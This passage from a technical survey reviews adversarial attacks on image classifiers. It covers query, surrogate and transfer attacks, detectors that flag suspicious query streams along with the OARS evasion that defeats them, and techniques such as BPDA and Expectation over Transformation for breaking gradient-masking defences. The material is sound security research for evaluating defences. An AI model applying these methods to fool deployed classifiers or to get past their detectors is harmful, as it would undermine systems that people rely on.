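Seeing the model's scores still helps an attacker greatly when the goal is to make the model give a particular label. According to Suya and colleagues, the best attack that saw only labels succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw all the scores almost always succeeded.

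### When the top score did not help

Many commercial services return scores for only a few labels, and the particular label an attacker wants is usually not among them at first. Ilyas and colleagues designed a method for this case that starts with a picture of the wanted class. It alternates between moving the picture towards the original and using NES to raise the wanted label's score, always keeping that label among those returned.

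Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for this situation and tried to improve it by replacing NES with the Square Attack. Like that attack, their version starts with a picture of the class the attacker wants, and it uses squares to bring the picture closer to the original picture. A fixed rule for when to move closer had worked for NES but made the Square Attack worse, so they used a threshold that halves whenever ten attempts in a row fail to bring the picture usefully closer.

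Both attacks could make up to 100,000 queries to a target that returned only its top label and that label's score. The new attack clearly beat the older one, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Its success rate passed 30%. But SignFlip, an attack run for comparison, did better than both at most query counts, even though it uses only the label.

The score can't have harmed the attacker, who could ignore it, but it seems to have helped little because it doesn't measure what the attacker needs. Once the model gives the picture the wanted label, the attacker still has to bring the picture closer to the original without losing that label. From a score of 0.9, the attacker can tell that there is probably room to move the picture, but not in which direction. Finding the direction from scores takes further queries, and an attack that uses only labels explores the same boundary without the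 extra step of raising the score.

Researchers have also put far more work into label attacks than into attacks for this case, so the result may reflect the available algorithms more than the value of the score. Suya and colleagues expect that a better attack could use the score to succeed much more often, although their first attempts show that designing one isn't easy.

None of this applies to an attacker who will accept any wrong label. The correct label ranks first until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can always see its score. Most attacks designed for models that return every label's score need only this one, so they work unchanged.

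### Saving queries with surrogates

A surrogate can suggest which changes to test. In the Subspace Attack, Yan and colleagues use the gradients of several surrogates in place of random patterns:

1. Pick one surrogate at random and calculate its gradient at the current image.
2. Use two queries to test whether leaning towards that gradient, or away from it, raises the target's loss faster.
3. Adjust a running estimate of the target's gradient accordingly.
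4. Take a PGD step with the estimate, and start again.

They also switch off random parts of the surrogate in step 1, so that a few surrogates can supply many different gradients. The table gives the median number of queries, with the failure rate in brackets, for attacks that accept any wrong label:

| Target | NES | Bandits | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 1,300 (3.5%) | 266 (1.2%) | 60 (0.3%) |
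| PyramidNet (CIFAR-10) | 1,300 (5.1%) | 610 (1.2%) | 184 (0.7%) |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 800 (19.3%) | 222 (4.2%) | 96 (1.1%) |
| PNAS-Net (ImageNet) | 1,300 (38.5%) | 552 (12.1%) | 160 (4.2%) |
| SENet (ImageNet) | 900 (17.9%) | 300 (6.4%) | 66 (1.9%) |

The attack can work well even with poor surrogates. Yan and colleagues report that when they trained the surrogates on a small dataset that shared no images with the target's, their attack still needed up to two times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attacks, and up to four times fewer at the median. It also failed much less often. A misleading surrogate ruins a pure transfer attack, but here the attacker uses the target's answers to correct for it, so poor guidance mostly just wastes two queries.

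On Inception-v3, however, the Square Attack needed a median of only 24 queries without a surrogate, while the Subspace Attack needed 96 with surrogates, so a better search method saved more queries than surrogates did.

An attacker can combine transfer and query attacks. Suya and colleagues first attacked an ensemble of four surrogates and sent the results to the target, then ran the Square Attack only on images that had failed to transfer. The combination averaged 117 queries per image, compared with 2,317 for the Square Attack alone, and both succeeded on every image. If the images that failed to transfer took as many queries as usual, about 95% of all images must have transferred at the first attempt, and most of the saving would come from these images, which needed hardly any queries.

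*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks on the same set of models. Attacks that used surrogates outperformed the others, both when the target model returned scores and when it returned only labels. But Liu and colleagues warn that such attacks are much less effective when the surrogate and target have very different architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer.

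### An attack with a guarantee

None of these attacks is certain to succeed. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, proved that, under certain assumptions, their attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. It needs only labels, along with a collection of images similar to the target's:

1. Choose the 299 images in the collection that are closest to the one under attack, and ask the target to label them.
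2. Train a small surrogate on these images and the original until it reproduces all the target's labels.
3. Run a gradient attack on the surrogate and send the result to the target.
4. If the target gets it wrong, stop. Otherwise add the failed example to the surrogate's training data, with the target's label, and return to step 2.

After each failure, the next example has to lie close to the last one. The permitted distance is $t$ times the distance between the two previous examples, where $t$ is slightly less than 1.

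The proof works by contradiction. The retrained surrogate classifies the last failed example correctly, by some minimum margin $c$. The next example must fool the surrogate from a very short distance away, so the surrogate's output has to change quickly. If its output can change only at a limited rate $\gamma$, this eventually becomes impossible. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the attack must therefore have fooled the target by round $n-1$, where $n$ is the first number for which

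$$t^{\,n-1}\,\epsilon\,\gamma \leq c$$

Chistyakova and Pautov used $t = 0.99$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ were 100 times $c$, the limit would be 459 rounds.

The proof assumes that the surrogate can always match the target's labels with the required margin, and that the same limit on the surrogate's rate of change holds in every round. It also assumes the gradient attack on the surrogate succeeds every time, even as the search area shrinks. The guarantee depends most on this last assumption, because if the target has no adversarial examples within the budget, the attack on the surrogate must fail at some point and the guarantee no longer applies. So the theorem cannot show in advance that a particular model is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov say users can check the assumptions in practice, and they list weakening the assumption that the attack always succeeds as future work.

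They tested the method on 100 ImageNet images, with about 500 queries per image. All the attacks in the table succeeded on every image, so the useful comparison is the average size of the largest change to any pixel value:

| Attack | Answers used | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | labels | 0.361 | 0.563 |
| GeoDA | labels | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| Contract And Conquer | labels | 0.153 | 0.165 |
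| Contract And Conquer | scores | 0.122 | 0.144 |

Even the smallest of these averages is more than twice the 0.05 budget used in the earlier tests. Three of the four averages for Contract And Conquer also exceed the paper's initial search radius of 0.125, so those tests must have allowed larger changes. HopSkipJump and GeoDA had no similar images to learn from, so Contract And Conquer benefits from extra data as well as from its design.

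The last two rows nearly isolate the value of scores, because the method and the number of queries are almost the same. Scores reduced the change needed to fool the model by 20% on the ResNet-50 and 13% on the ViT. This benefit is much smaller than the 2018 experiment suggested, perhaps because the surrogate already provides most of the information in the scores.

### Query limits and detection

When a service limits the number of queries, the best attack depends on the limit. Suya and colleagues compared two label attacks on Inception-v3. BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model of the target's answers to choose each query, succeeded more often than RayS when few queries were allowed. But BayesOpt needs so much computation that RayS was far more successful when both ran for the same amount of time.

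A service can also look for signs of an attack in progress. Most query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed keeping a history of queries and flagging those that look like steps in an attack. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a faster detector of this kind, which detected the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 queries on average, long before it could succeed.

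Such detectors make query access much less useful without changing what each answer reveals. They hinder label attacks most, since these usually need the most queries. An attack that needs only a dozen queries may finish before the detector reacts, and a pure transfer attack sends a single image, so the detector has nothing to compare it with.

The detector needs a threshold for how similar two queries must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, such as someone who uploads several frames of the same video. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch for a given rate of false alarms.

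Attackers can adapt too. Chen, Carlini and Wagner themselves described query blinding, in which the attacker disguises the queries so that they no longer look alike. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) presents OARS, an attack that uses the detector's refusals as an additional source of information. It first sends queries to find out how similar two images can be before the service rejects one, then spaces out later queries to stay within that limit. Adding OARS to existing attacks raised their success against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

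More recent results are mixed. Blacklight had a detection rate of 0% against the 2026 label attack by Liu and colleagues, which changes large blocks of the image at a time and so may make its queries look less alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS could beat its new detector only by adding a lot of noise to the image. In its tests of label attacks, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack always failed in five of the six configurations. In the sixth, HopSkipJump succeeded 35% of the time, after about 23,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack succeeded 55% of the time, after about 41,000.

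The paper also points out that some attacks designed to evade detectors work only if the attacker already knows roughly where the target's adversarial examples lie. An attacker without the weights would have to learn this by sending many similar queries, which the detector would probably flag.

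## Comparisons of published attacks by what they assume

Researchers have published hundreds of attacks, each with a success rate and an assumption about what the attacker knows. A survey can sort the attacks by their assumptions and compare the rates. This comparison covers far more kinds of attacker than a single experiment can, but attacks from different papers usually differ in other ways besides what the attacker knows.

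Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mainly from 2022 or later, and kept 20 for quality and relevance. They used their oracle framework to record each attacker's knowledge. They ran no attacks for the comparison and took its figures from nine of the papers, which reported results on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 for attacks in which any wrong label counts as success. Suya and colleagues searched the main security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2014 to 2023, followed up references, and found 164 black-box attacks. They also reran some of the attacks under equal conditions.

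### Reported success against undefended models

The table gives the average success rates that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled for undefended ImageNet models. The transfer attackers had the target's training data, its training method, and a list of its possible architectures.

| What the attacker has | Attack | Success rate | What the budget limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | MASSA | 99.49% | total length of the change |
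| Scores | Pixle | 98.5% | number of pixels changed |
| Surrogates | BIA | 93.48% | largest change to any value |
| Surrogates | ATA | 79.65% | number of pixels changed |
| Surrogates | LGV | 72.4% | largest change to any value |
| Weights | ATA | 100% | number of pixels changed |
| Weights and similar data | SSAH | 98.56% | no fixed limit |
| Weights and training data | BIA | 97.82% | largest change to any value |
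| Weights, according to the survey | LGV | 97.1% | largest change to any value |

The survey also gives SSAH's rate as 95.56% in one place, but its score for the attack, 0.915, fits only the higher figure.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that query access alone is enough to reliably fool an undefended model, and that transfer attacks come close to attacks that use the weights. The first conclusion is safe, but the differences between the rows are much harder to interpret. MASSA, which uses only labels, has a higher success rate than Pixle, which uses scores, even though anyone with the scores can work out the labels. Both rates are near 100%, and the two attacks' limits on how much they change the input can't be measured in a common unit.

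The three transfer attacks in the table assume the same knowledge, but their highest and lowest success rates are 21 percentage points apart. This is about three times the gap between the best of them and the best attack that has access to the model's weights. A fourth transfer attack, a version of SSAH, reached only 19.14%, on a single model.

BIA can be compared more directly, because the survey lists it both with and without the weights. It scored 4.3 points higher with the weights, but the target models differed. BIA without the weights did worst on Inception-v3, at 85.76%, and nobody reported a result with the weights for that model. Leaving out Inception-v3 reduces the gap to 2.4 points.

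### How a comparison across papers goes wrong

The LGV figures show how easily such a comparison can mislead. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 surrogate further, saving several sets of its weights along the way, and then attacked those saved versions. The survey lists 97.1% under attacks with access to the target's weights, but that figure matches the paper's result for transfer to a separately trained ResNet-50, where the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its weights.

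The 72.4% is the average of LGV's success rates on three of the eight targets (89.6%, 82.2% and 45.4%). The same version of the attack averaged 79.4% over all seven targets whose architecture differed from the surrogate's.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also used the wrong ordinary error rates when they calculated LGV's scores. They took rates of 23% to 29% from the BIA paper, whose success rates include images that the models would have misclassified anyway. Gubri and colleagues tested LGV only on images that all eight targets classified correctly, so the targets' ordinary error rate on those images was zero. On Inception-v3, this mistake gave LGV a score of 0.149 instead of $0.454^2 = 0.206$.

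The two authors suspected that BIA's lead over LGV came partly from a better algorithm and partly from different budgets. They later tested this with Christopher Srinivasa in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which ran both attacks with a budget of 4/255 on the same 68 undefended ImageNet models. This time LGV did better, causing an error rate of 63.13% to BIA's 50.54%, compared with 24.22% without an attack. SSAH raised the error rate by less than 2 points.

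Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers on transfer attacks and likewise found no standard way of testing them, which can bias comparisons.

### What data and training knowledge add

Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw a further conclusion from their tables: knowing the training data and method matters little to an attacker who has the weights and a great deal to one who doesn't. Much of their evidence comes from CIFAR-10:

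| What the attacker has | Attack | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated data, training method | BIA | 47.19% | – |
| Similar data, architecture, loss and optimiser | AEG | 87.0% | – |
| Training data, loss and optimiser | AEG | 92.62% | 42.52% |
| Scores | Pixle | 100% | – |
| Weights, similar data | SSAH | 99.96% | 21.32% |
| Weights, similar data, training loss | A³ | – | 42.13% |
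| Weights, training loss | ACG | – | 41.70% |

For attackers who have the weights, the ImageNet results are poor evidence because the attacks succeed almost every time, leaving no room for extra knowledge to improve them. The last two rows of the CIFAR-10 table are better evidence. Both papers used models from RobustBench, and the survey compares the two attacks on the same 12 entries. A³, which had similar data as well as the weights, did better on 11 of them, but by only 0.43 points on average. This small advantage may not come from the data, since the two algorithms also differ. The result is consistent with the earlier argument that an ideal attacker with the weights gains nothing from the training data.

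For attackers without the weights, the survey's main evidence is a comparison of BIA, which used unrelated data (47.19%), with AEG, which used the training data (92.62%). But these are different algorithms, and the BIA result comes from a single custom-built model that no other paper attacked. Inkawhich and colleagues used ImageNet surrogates against scene classifiers and caused errors on at least 75% of images, so an attacker with unrelated data is not necessarily limited to 47%.

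The two versions of AEG allow a closer comparison. AEG fooled a ResNet-18 87.0% of the time when the attacker had data from the same source as the target's training examples, but not the examples themselves. It fooled a ResNet-18 97.3% of the time when the attacker had the training data, even though this attacker knew less about the architecture. The 10-point difference is probably a fairer estimate of how much the training data helped this attack, but the paper doesn't give the target's error rate on unaltered inputs for the first test.

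The survey also calls training information essential to transfer attacks. Its tables can't show this, because every transfer attack in them assumes some knowledge of the training method, so there are none without it for comparison. The experiments on surrogates suggest that the most useful thing to know is whether the target had adversarial training.

### Transfer attacks on defended models

AEG's score against defended CIFAR-10 models was 0.167, slightly higher than the 0.163 for A³ and 0.160 for ACG, both of which had access to the models' weights. Fenaux and Kerschbaum take this as a sign that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought. They report AEG's average success rate as 47.52%, but the five rates they averaged give 42.52%, the figure in the table above.

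The more serious problem is that AEG attacked different models from A³ and ACG, whose targets came from RobustBench's ranking of defences. Four of AEG's five defended targets used ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made with other, fixed models. AEG succeeded 41% to 52% of the time on these. The fifth used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and AEG raised its error rate from 12.9% to only 21.6%.

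The scoring rule also helped AEG because it favours attacks on less accurate models, and AEG's targets had a higher average error rate before the attack (15.76%, compared with 12.51%). Measured by the increase in error rate alone, AEG, the transfer attack, did slightly worse than A³, adding 26.8 points compared with 29.6.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, made the comparison on identical defended models. They tested attacks on ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 4/255 and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction. The table gives results for two of the models:

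| Attack | What it uses | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | weights | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | labels | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| LGV | an undefended surrogate | 2.92% | 1.03% |

Here the attacks do rank in the order expected from the inclusion proofs: those that use the model's weights do best, followed by those that use its scores and then those that use only its labels. LGV fooled an undefended ResNet-50 about 90% of the time, but that result is almost no help in predicting how it would do against a defended one.

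A defended surrogate helps, as in the earlier experiments. Against the Swin-L, it raised the success rate of a transfer attack called GHOST from 0.53% to 8.16%. The success rate of BASES, which uses queries to decide how much to rely on each of its surrogates, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when its surrogates included defended models. AutoAttack, which uses the target model's weights, still succeeded about twice as often as BASES and three times as often as GHOST.

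Djilani and colleagues also found that the choice of target can favour one kind of attacker. One defence, which combines a defended model with an undefended one, ranked second among their nine models against AutoAttack but did worse against several transfer attacks than older models with plain adversarial training. They suspect the undefended half is vulnerable to attacks developed on ordinary surrogate models.

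### Two attacks with nearly the same knowledge

SSAH and A³ attacked the same defended CIFAR-10 model, a WideResNet trained with the TRADES method. The model's error rate was 15.08% without an attack, 21.32% under SSAH and 46.99% under A³, so A³ added about five times as many errors as SSAH.

Both attackers had the weights and similar data. The survey lists one difference, that A³ also used the training loss, but describes this as unlikely to explain the gap. Even that difference may not exist, because *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), which introduced A³, describes using a margin loss. Like Carlini and Wagner's loss, it requires no knowledge of training.

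A³ is built for testing defences. It learns which starting directions work well against a particular model, gives up on images that seem too hard, and spends the saved steps on the others. SSAH has a different aim, as Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, explain. It minimises

$$\lambda\, D(x, x') + S(x, x')$$

where $D$ measures how much the image changes once its fine detail has been removed, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to this, 0.1 by default. $S$ falls as the network's internal description of the altered image moves away from that of the original and towards that of a very different image. SSAH therefore tries to hide its changes in edges and texture, where people are less likely to notice them.

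SSAH tries to keep its changes small, and it does this well. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, SSAH and PGD both succeeded almost every time, but the average length of the change was 0.26 for SSAH and 1.28 for PGD. Fooling a defended model usually takes a larger change, which SSAH tries to avoid. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that SSAH uses its information poorly against defended models, but part of the 26-point gap probably comes from the two attacks' different goals. Either way, two attackers with practically the same knowledge got very different results. ACG, which shares A³'s goal, reached 47.18% on the same model.

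### Giving rival attacks the same knowledge

A new attack can look better than an old one simply because it has more information. Suya and colleagues found an example in ODS-RGF, a score-query attack that uses surrogates to choose which changes to test. The paper introducing ODS-RGF reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

Suya and colleagues' combination of a transfer attack with the Square Attack, described earlier, gives the Square Attack the same four surrogate models as the newer attack it is compared with.

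| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | four | 100% | 117 |

When both attacks had the same knowledge, the older one needed less than a tenth of the queries and never failed. The original comparison had not separated the benefit of the surrogates from that of the new algorithm. Suya and colleagues also recommend comparing an attack with others that use less information. They did this and found that a label-only attack beat their own attack, which used the top score.

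Differences in computing time can also distort a comparison. Researchers usually run every transfer attack for the same number of steps, typically 10 when any wrong label will do. But some attacks need much more computation per step, and an attacker cares about the total time. Suya and colleagues ran 11 transfer attacks that tried to make a DenseNet-201 output a chosen label, first for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

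MIDI-FGSM, an extension of the basic gradient attack, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both took the same number of steps. But it was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same amount of time. Running MIDI-FGSM for more than the usual 40 steps raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than a third attack, Admix-FGSM, took to finish 40 steps. An attacker relying on the published results would therefore have chosen a less effective attack for the time available.

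Running a transfer attack for more steps doesn't always help, and the attacker has no reliable way of knowing when to stop. The attacks reached a 100% success rate on the surrogates almost immediately, and success on the target kept rising after that. But against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept rising.

Easy tests also hide differences between attacks. On an undefended Inception-v3, the random pattern that the Square Attack starts with fooled the model on about 35% of images. Against the adversarially trained Inception-v3, the best and worst transfer attacks differed by about 30 points. Suya and colleagues recommend testing with chosen labels, small budgets and defended models.

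### Combinations that hardly anyone has studied

Suya and colleagues arranged the 164 attacks in a grid of 24 cells. Its rows describe how closely the attacker's data match the target's and whether there are enough data to train a good model. Its columns describe the answers the attacker gets. Half of the cells are empty:

- plenty of unrelated data, with any kind of answers or none (four cells);
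- plenty of partly related data, with any kind of answers or none (four cells);
- a little partly related data, with labels or the top few scores (two cells);
- data from the target's own source, in any amount, with the top few scores (two cells).

Two other cells contain one attack each. In one, the attacker has no data and sees the top few scores, and in the other, the attacker has a little partly related data and sees all the scores.

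These gaps include some of the most realistic attackers. For example, many commercial services return only a few scores, and someone attacking a medical classifier may not have any of the hospital's images but can download all of ImageNet. The survey ends in 2023. Jalwana and colleagues have since filled part of the gap for attackers who have plenty of partly related data but no queries, by training surrogates on web images.

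Suya and colleagues also suggest combining evasion with attacks that copy a model or reconstruct its training data, which could help an attacker build better surrogates from queries. They did not test this, and it could take many queries. DisGUIDE, a method for copying a model without any data, needs at least 4 million for models trained on CIFAR-10.

The 20 papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum kept cover 17 combinations of knowledge. None of them includes an attacker who relies on queries and also knows the architecture or anything about the training method. Only one paper in their comparison tested an attack on defended ImageNet models, and that attack used the weights. None of the 83 papers they gathered describes an attacker who knows about a particular defence and designs the attack around it.

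## Tests of defences in which full access gave the weaker attack

Thermometer encoding, a defence for image classifiers, kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its developers attacked it using the model's weights. Adversarial examples made on a different network, using nothing from the defended model, lowered its accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues took this difference as a sign that the first attack was faulty. Their own attack, which also used the weights, lowered accuracy to 30%.

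The cause was gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget but the model's gradients don't lead to them. Because developers relied on PGD and similar attacks to test their defences, masking made many weak defences look strong.

### How gradients become useless

Athalye and colleagues trace unusable gradients to operations with no useful slope, to randomness and to very deep computation.

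Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, and the row doesn't change until the value passes 0.7 and another digit flips. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it isn't useful to an attacker.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real encoding to get the model's answer, and uses a smooth substitute only when working backwards from the loss to the pixels. For level $k$ of ten, the substitute is

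$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/10,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

At $x = 0.66$, the substitute rises with $x$ for the first six levels, so the attacker gets a gradient. This gradient is approximate but usually points in a useful direction, though the attack may need more steps. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes worked far worse or not at all on the defences where Athalye and colleagues tried it.

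Many defences pass the image through a filter that changes it only slightly before the classifier sees it. The attacker can ignore the filter when computing the gradient and use the classifier's gradient at the filtered image.

A developer can also make the gradient unreliable by accident. One defence passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$, which mathematically equals $y$ but gives unstable gradients on a computer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke the defence by deleting that step.

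With a randomised defence, the gradient changes every time the attacker calculates it. An attacker can average it over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Here $t$ is a random change to the image, such as a crop, and $f$ is the classifier. One defence randomly resized each ImageNet picture and added a random border. Its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over newly drawn sizes and borders and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

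A defence that runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in, creates a very deep computation. The gradient is a product with one factor for each round. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, it reaches the pixels at about $10^{-15}$ of its original size.

The attacker can get around this problem by reparameterising, which means searching over something other than pixels. Suppose the defence $g$ cleans an image through a long loop. The attacker looks for a function $h$ whose output images the loop does not change, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then adjusts $z$. The gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

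Defense-GAN uses a generator network, which turns a short list of numbers into an image, to replace each input with the closest image the generator can make. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, but the real one's search was imperfect and altered them, so the team used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, another defence with very deep computation, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

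### A gap of 20

A classifier can have a useless gradient without any special component, simply because it is very confident. Take a model with two labels whose raw score for the correct label $y$ is 20 higher than its score for the wrong label $j$. The probability it gives the wrong label is

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{20}} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient of cross-entropy. With two labels it is

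$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\nabla_x z_y + p_j \nabla_x z_j = p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

An attacker could instead use the gap, $z_j - z_y$, as the attack loss. Its gradient is the part in brackets, without the factor of two in a billion.

In exact arithmetic the factor would not harm PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs. But computers round, and the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ away from it, so the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1 and $1 - p_y$ becomes zero. The gradient then loses the term that lowers the correct label's score and keeps only the one that raises the wrong label's. If the gap is large enough, $p_j$ also becomes zero, and so does the whole gradient.

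Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this in ordinary, undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, a ResNet-20 gave raw scores of 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of about 98 made the gradient exactly zero, while a similar image with a gap of about 37 still had one. The table shows the network's accuracy under the same gradient attack with two losses:

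| Budget | Cross-entropy | Gap between raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

With cross-entropy loss, the attack got weaker as the budget grew. In the last row, the attacker could turn any image into any other, yet the network still appeared to be right 64.4% of the time.

Knowing how developers usually train such networks only made an attacker more likely to choose the wrong function, cross-entropy. An attacker with the same weights who knew nothing about the training and chose the gap would have succeeded every time.

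The same problem explains why defensive distillation, an early defence, appeared to work. The developer divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, during training and stops dividing them afterwards. If $T$ is 20, a gap between scores that counted as 1 during training counts as 20 afterwards. According to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%, and attacking the raw scores restored it to almost 100%. Distillation did not affect the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's labels.

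Multiplying all the raw scores by a constant leaves every decision unchanged, so a good attack loss should ignore it too. The plain gap doesn't, and extreme scaling could still cause trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another gap:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_j - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

where $j$ is now the highest-scoring wrong label, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. If the correct label scores 20 and the others 0 and −5, the loss is $-20/25 = -0.8$, and it stays there if all three scores are ten times larger. The formula needs at least three labels, so Mahmood and colleagues used only the top half for ballots.

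Croce and Hein compared the effects of the loss and the algorithm on attacks against 43 defended models. Ordinary PGD with momentum reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with the DLR loss. APGD, their version of PGD that sets its own step size, reduced it to 54.0% and 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

### A history of broken defences

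Papernot and colleagues gave an early description of gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They showed that an attacker could get around distillation by using a surrogate model, whose gradients were intact. The same method worked on a model trained to resist small changes, of up to 0.15 per pixel value. That model misclassified up to 71.25% of the surrogate's adversarial examples. The method failed against a model trained to resist changes of 0.3, so that defence did more than mask gradients.

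*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that a network trained on one-step attacks can learn to mask its gradients, reducing its training loss by making the gradient uninformative near each training image. One-step attacks using the network's own weights then did worse than one-step attacks transferred from other models. Taking a small random step before calculating the gradient made the attack using the model's own weights stronger on every model tested. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, this modified attack beat a two-step attack, even though it calculates only one gradient.

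Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on unusable gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, performed as their developers had claimed.

A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone. The encoding's developers had trained their network on examples from their own weak attack, so the training did not make it resistant to a strong one.

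After this, developers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of developers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defences and broke every one. Many of the developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence.

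One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This makes the loss jump up and down even when the image changes by only a thousandth of the pixel range. The gradient gives the slope only within the flat stretch between two jumps, so it doesn't show how the loss changes beyond them. Tramèr and colleagues instead measured the average slope around each image, using 20,000 random perturbations at every step. Accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

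In another case, the attack lacked the right goal. The defence added noise to each image and rejected it if the raw scores changed suspiciously. PGD's examples gave themselves away by being too confident, and the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack lay so close to the decision boundary that noise undid them. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image $x_t$ of another class and minimised

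$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert^2$$

so that the altered image's raw scores matched those of a normal one. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples at most. Averaging over the noise as well brought that to zero.

### AutoAttack

Few developers have the time or the motive to attack their own work so thoroughly. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give them a minimum standard that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

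- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with DLR, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which searches at random using only the scores.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the developers' reported figures for all but one of 49 models from recent papers, not counting randomised ones. For the exception, the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. By 2022, RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

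Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and tests of the k-Winners-Take-All defence support this. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 18.5%, but the tailored attack reduced it to 0.16%. AutoAttack's result is best read as an upper limit on a model's robustness.

### When Square Attack beat PGD

Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 models with a limit on the change to each pixel value. Square Attack, which works without full access, found more adversarial examples than the full-access attack APGD with cross-entropy on seven of them. It found more than APGD with DLR on only one, k-Winners-Take-All. The DLR attack tried nine target labels, but an untargeted version run from five starting points gave the same result.

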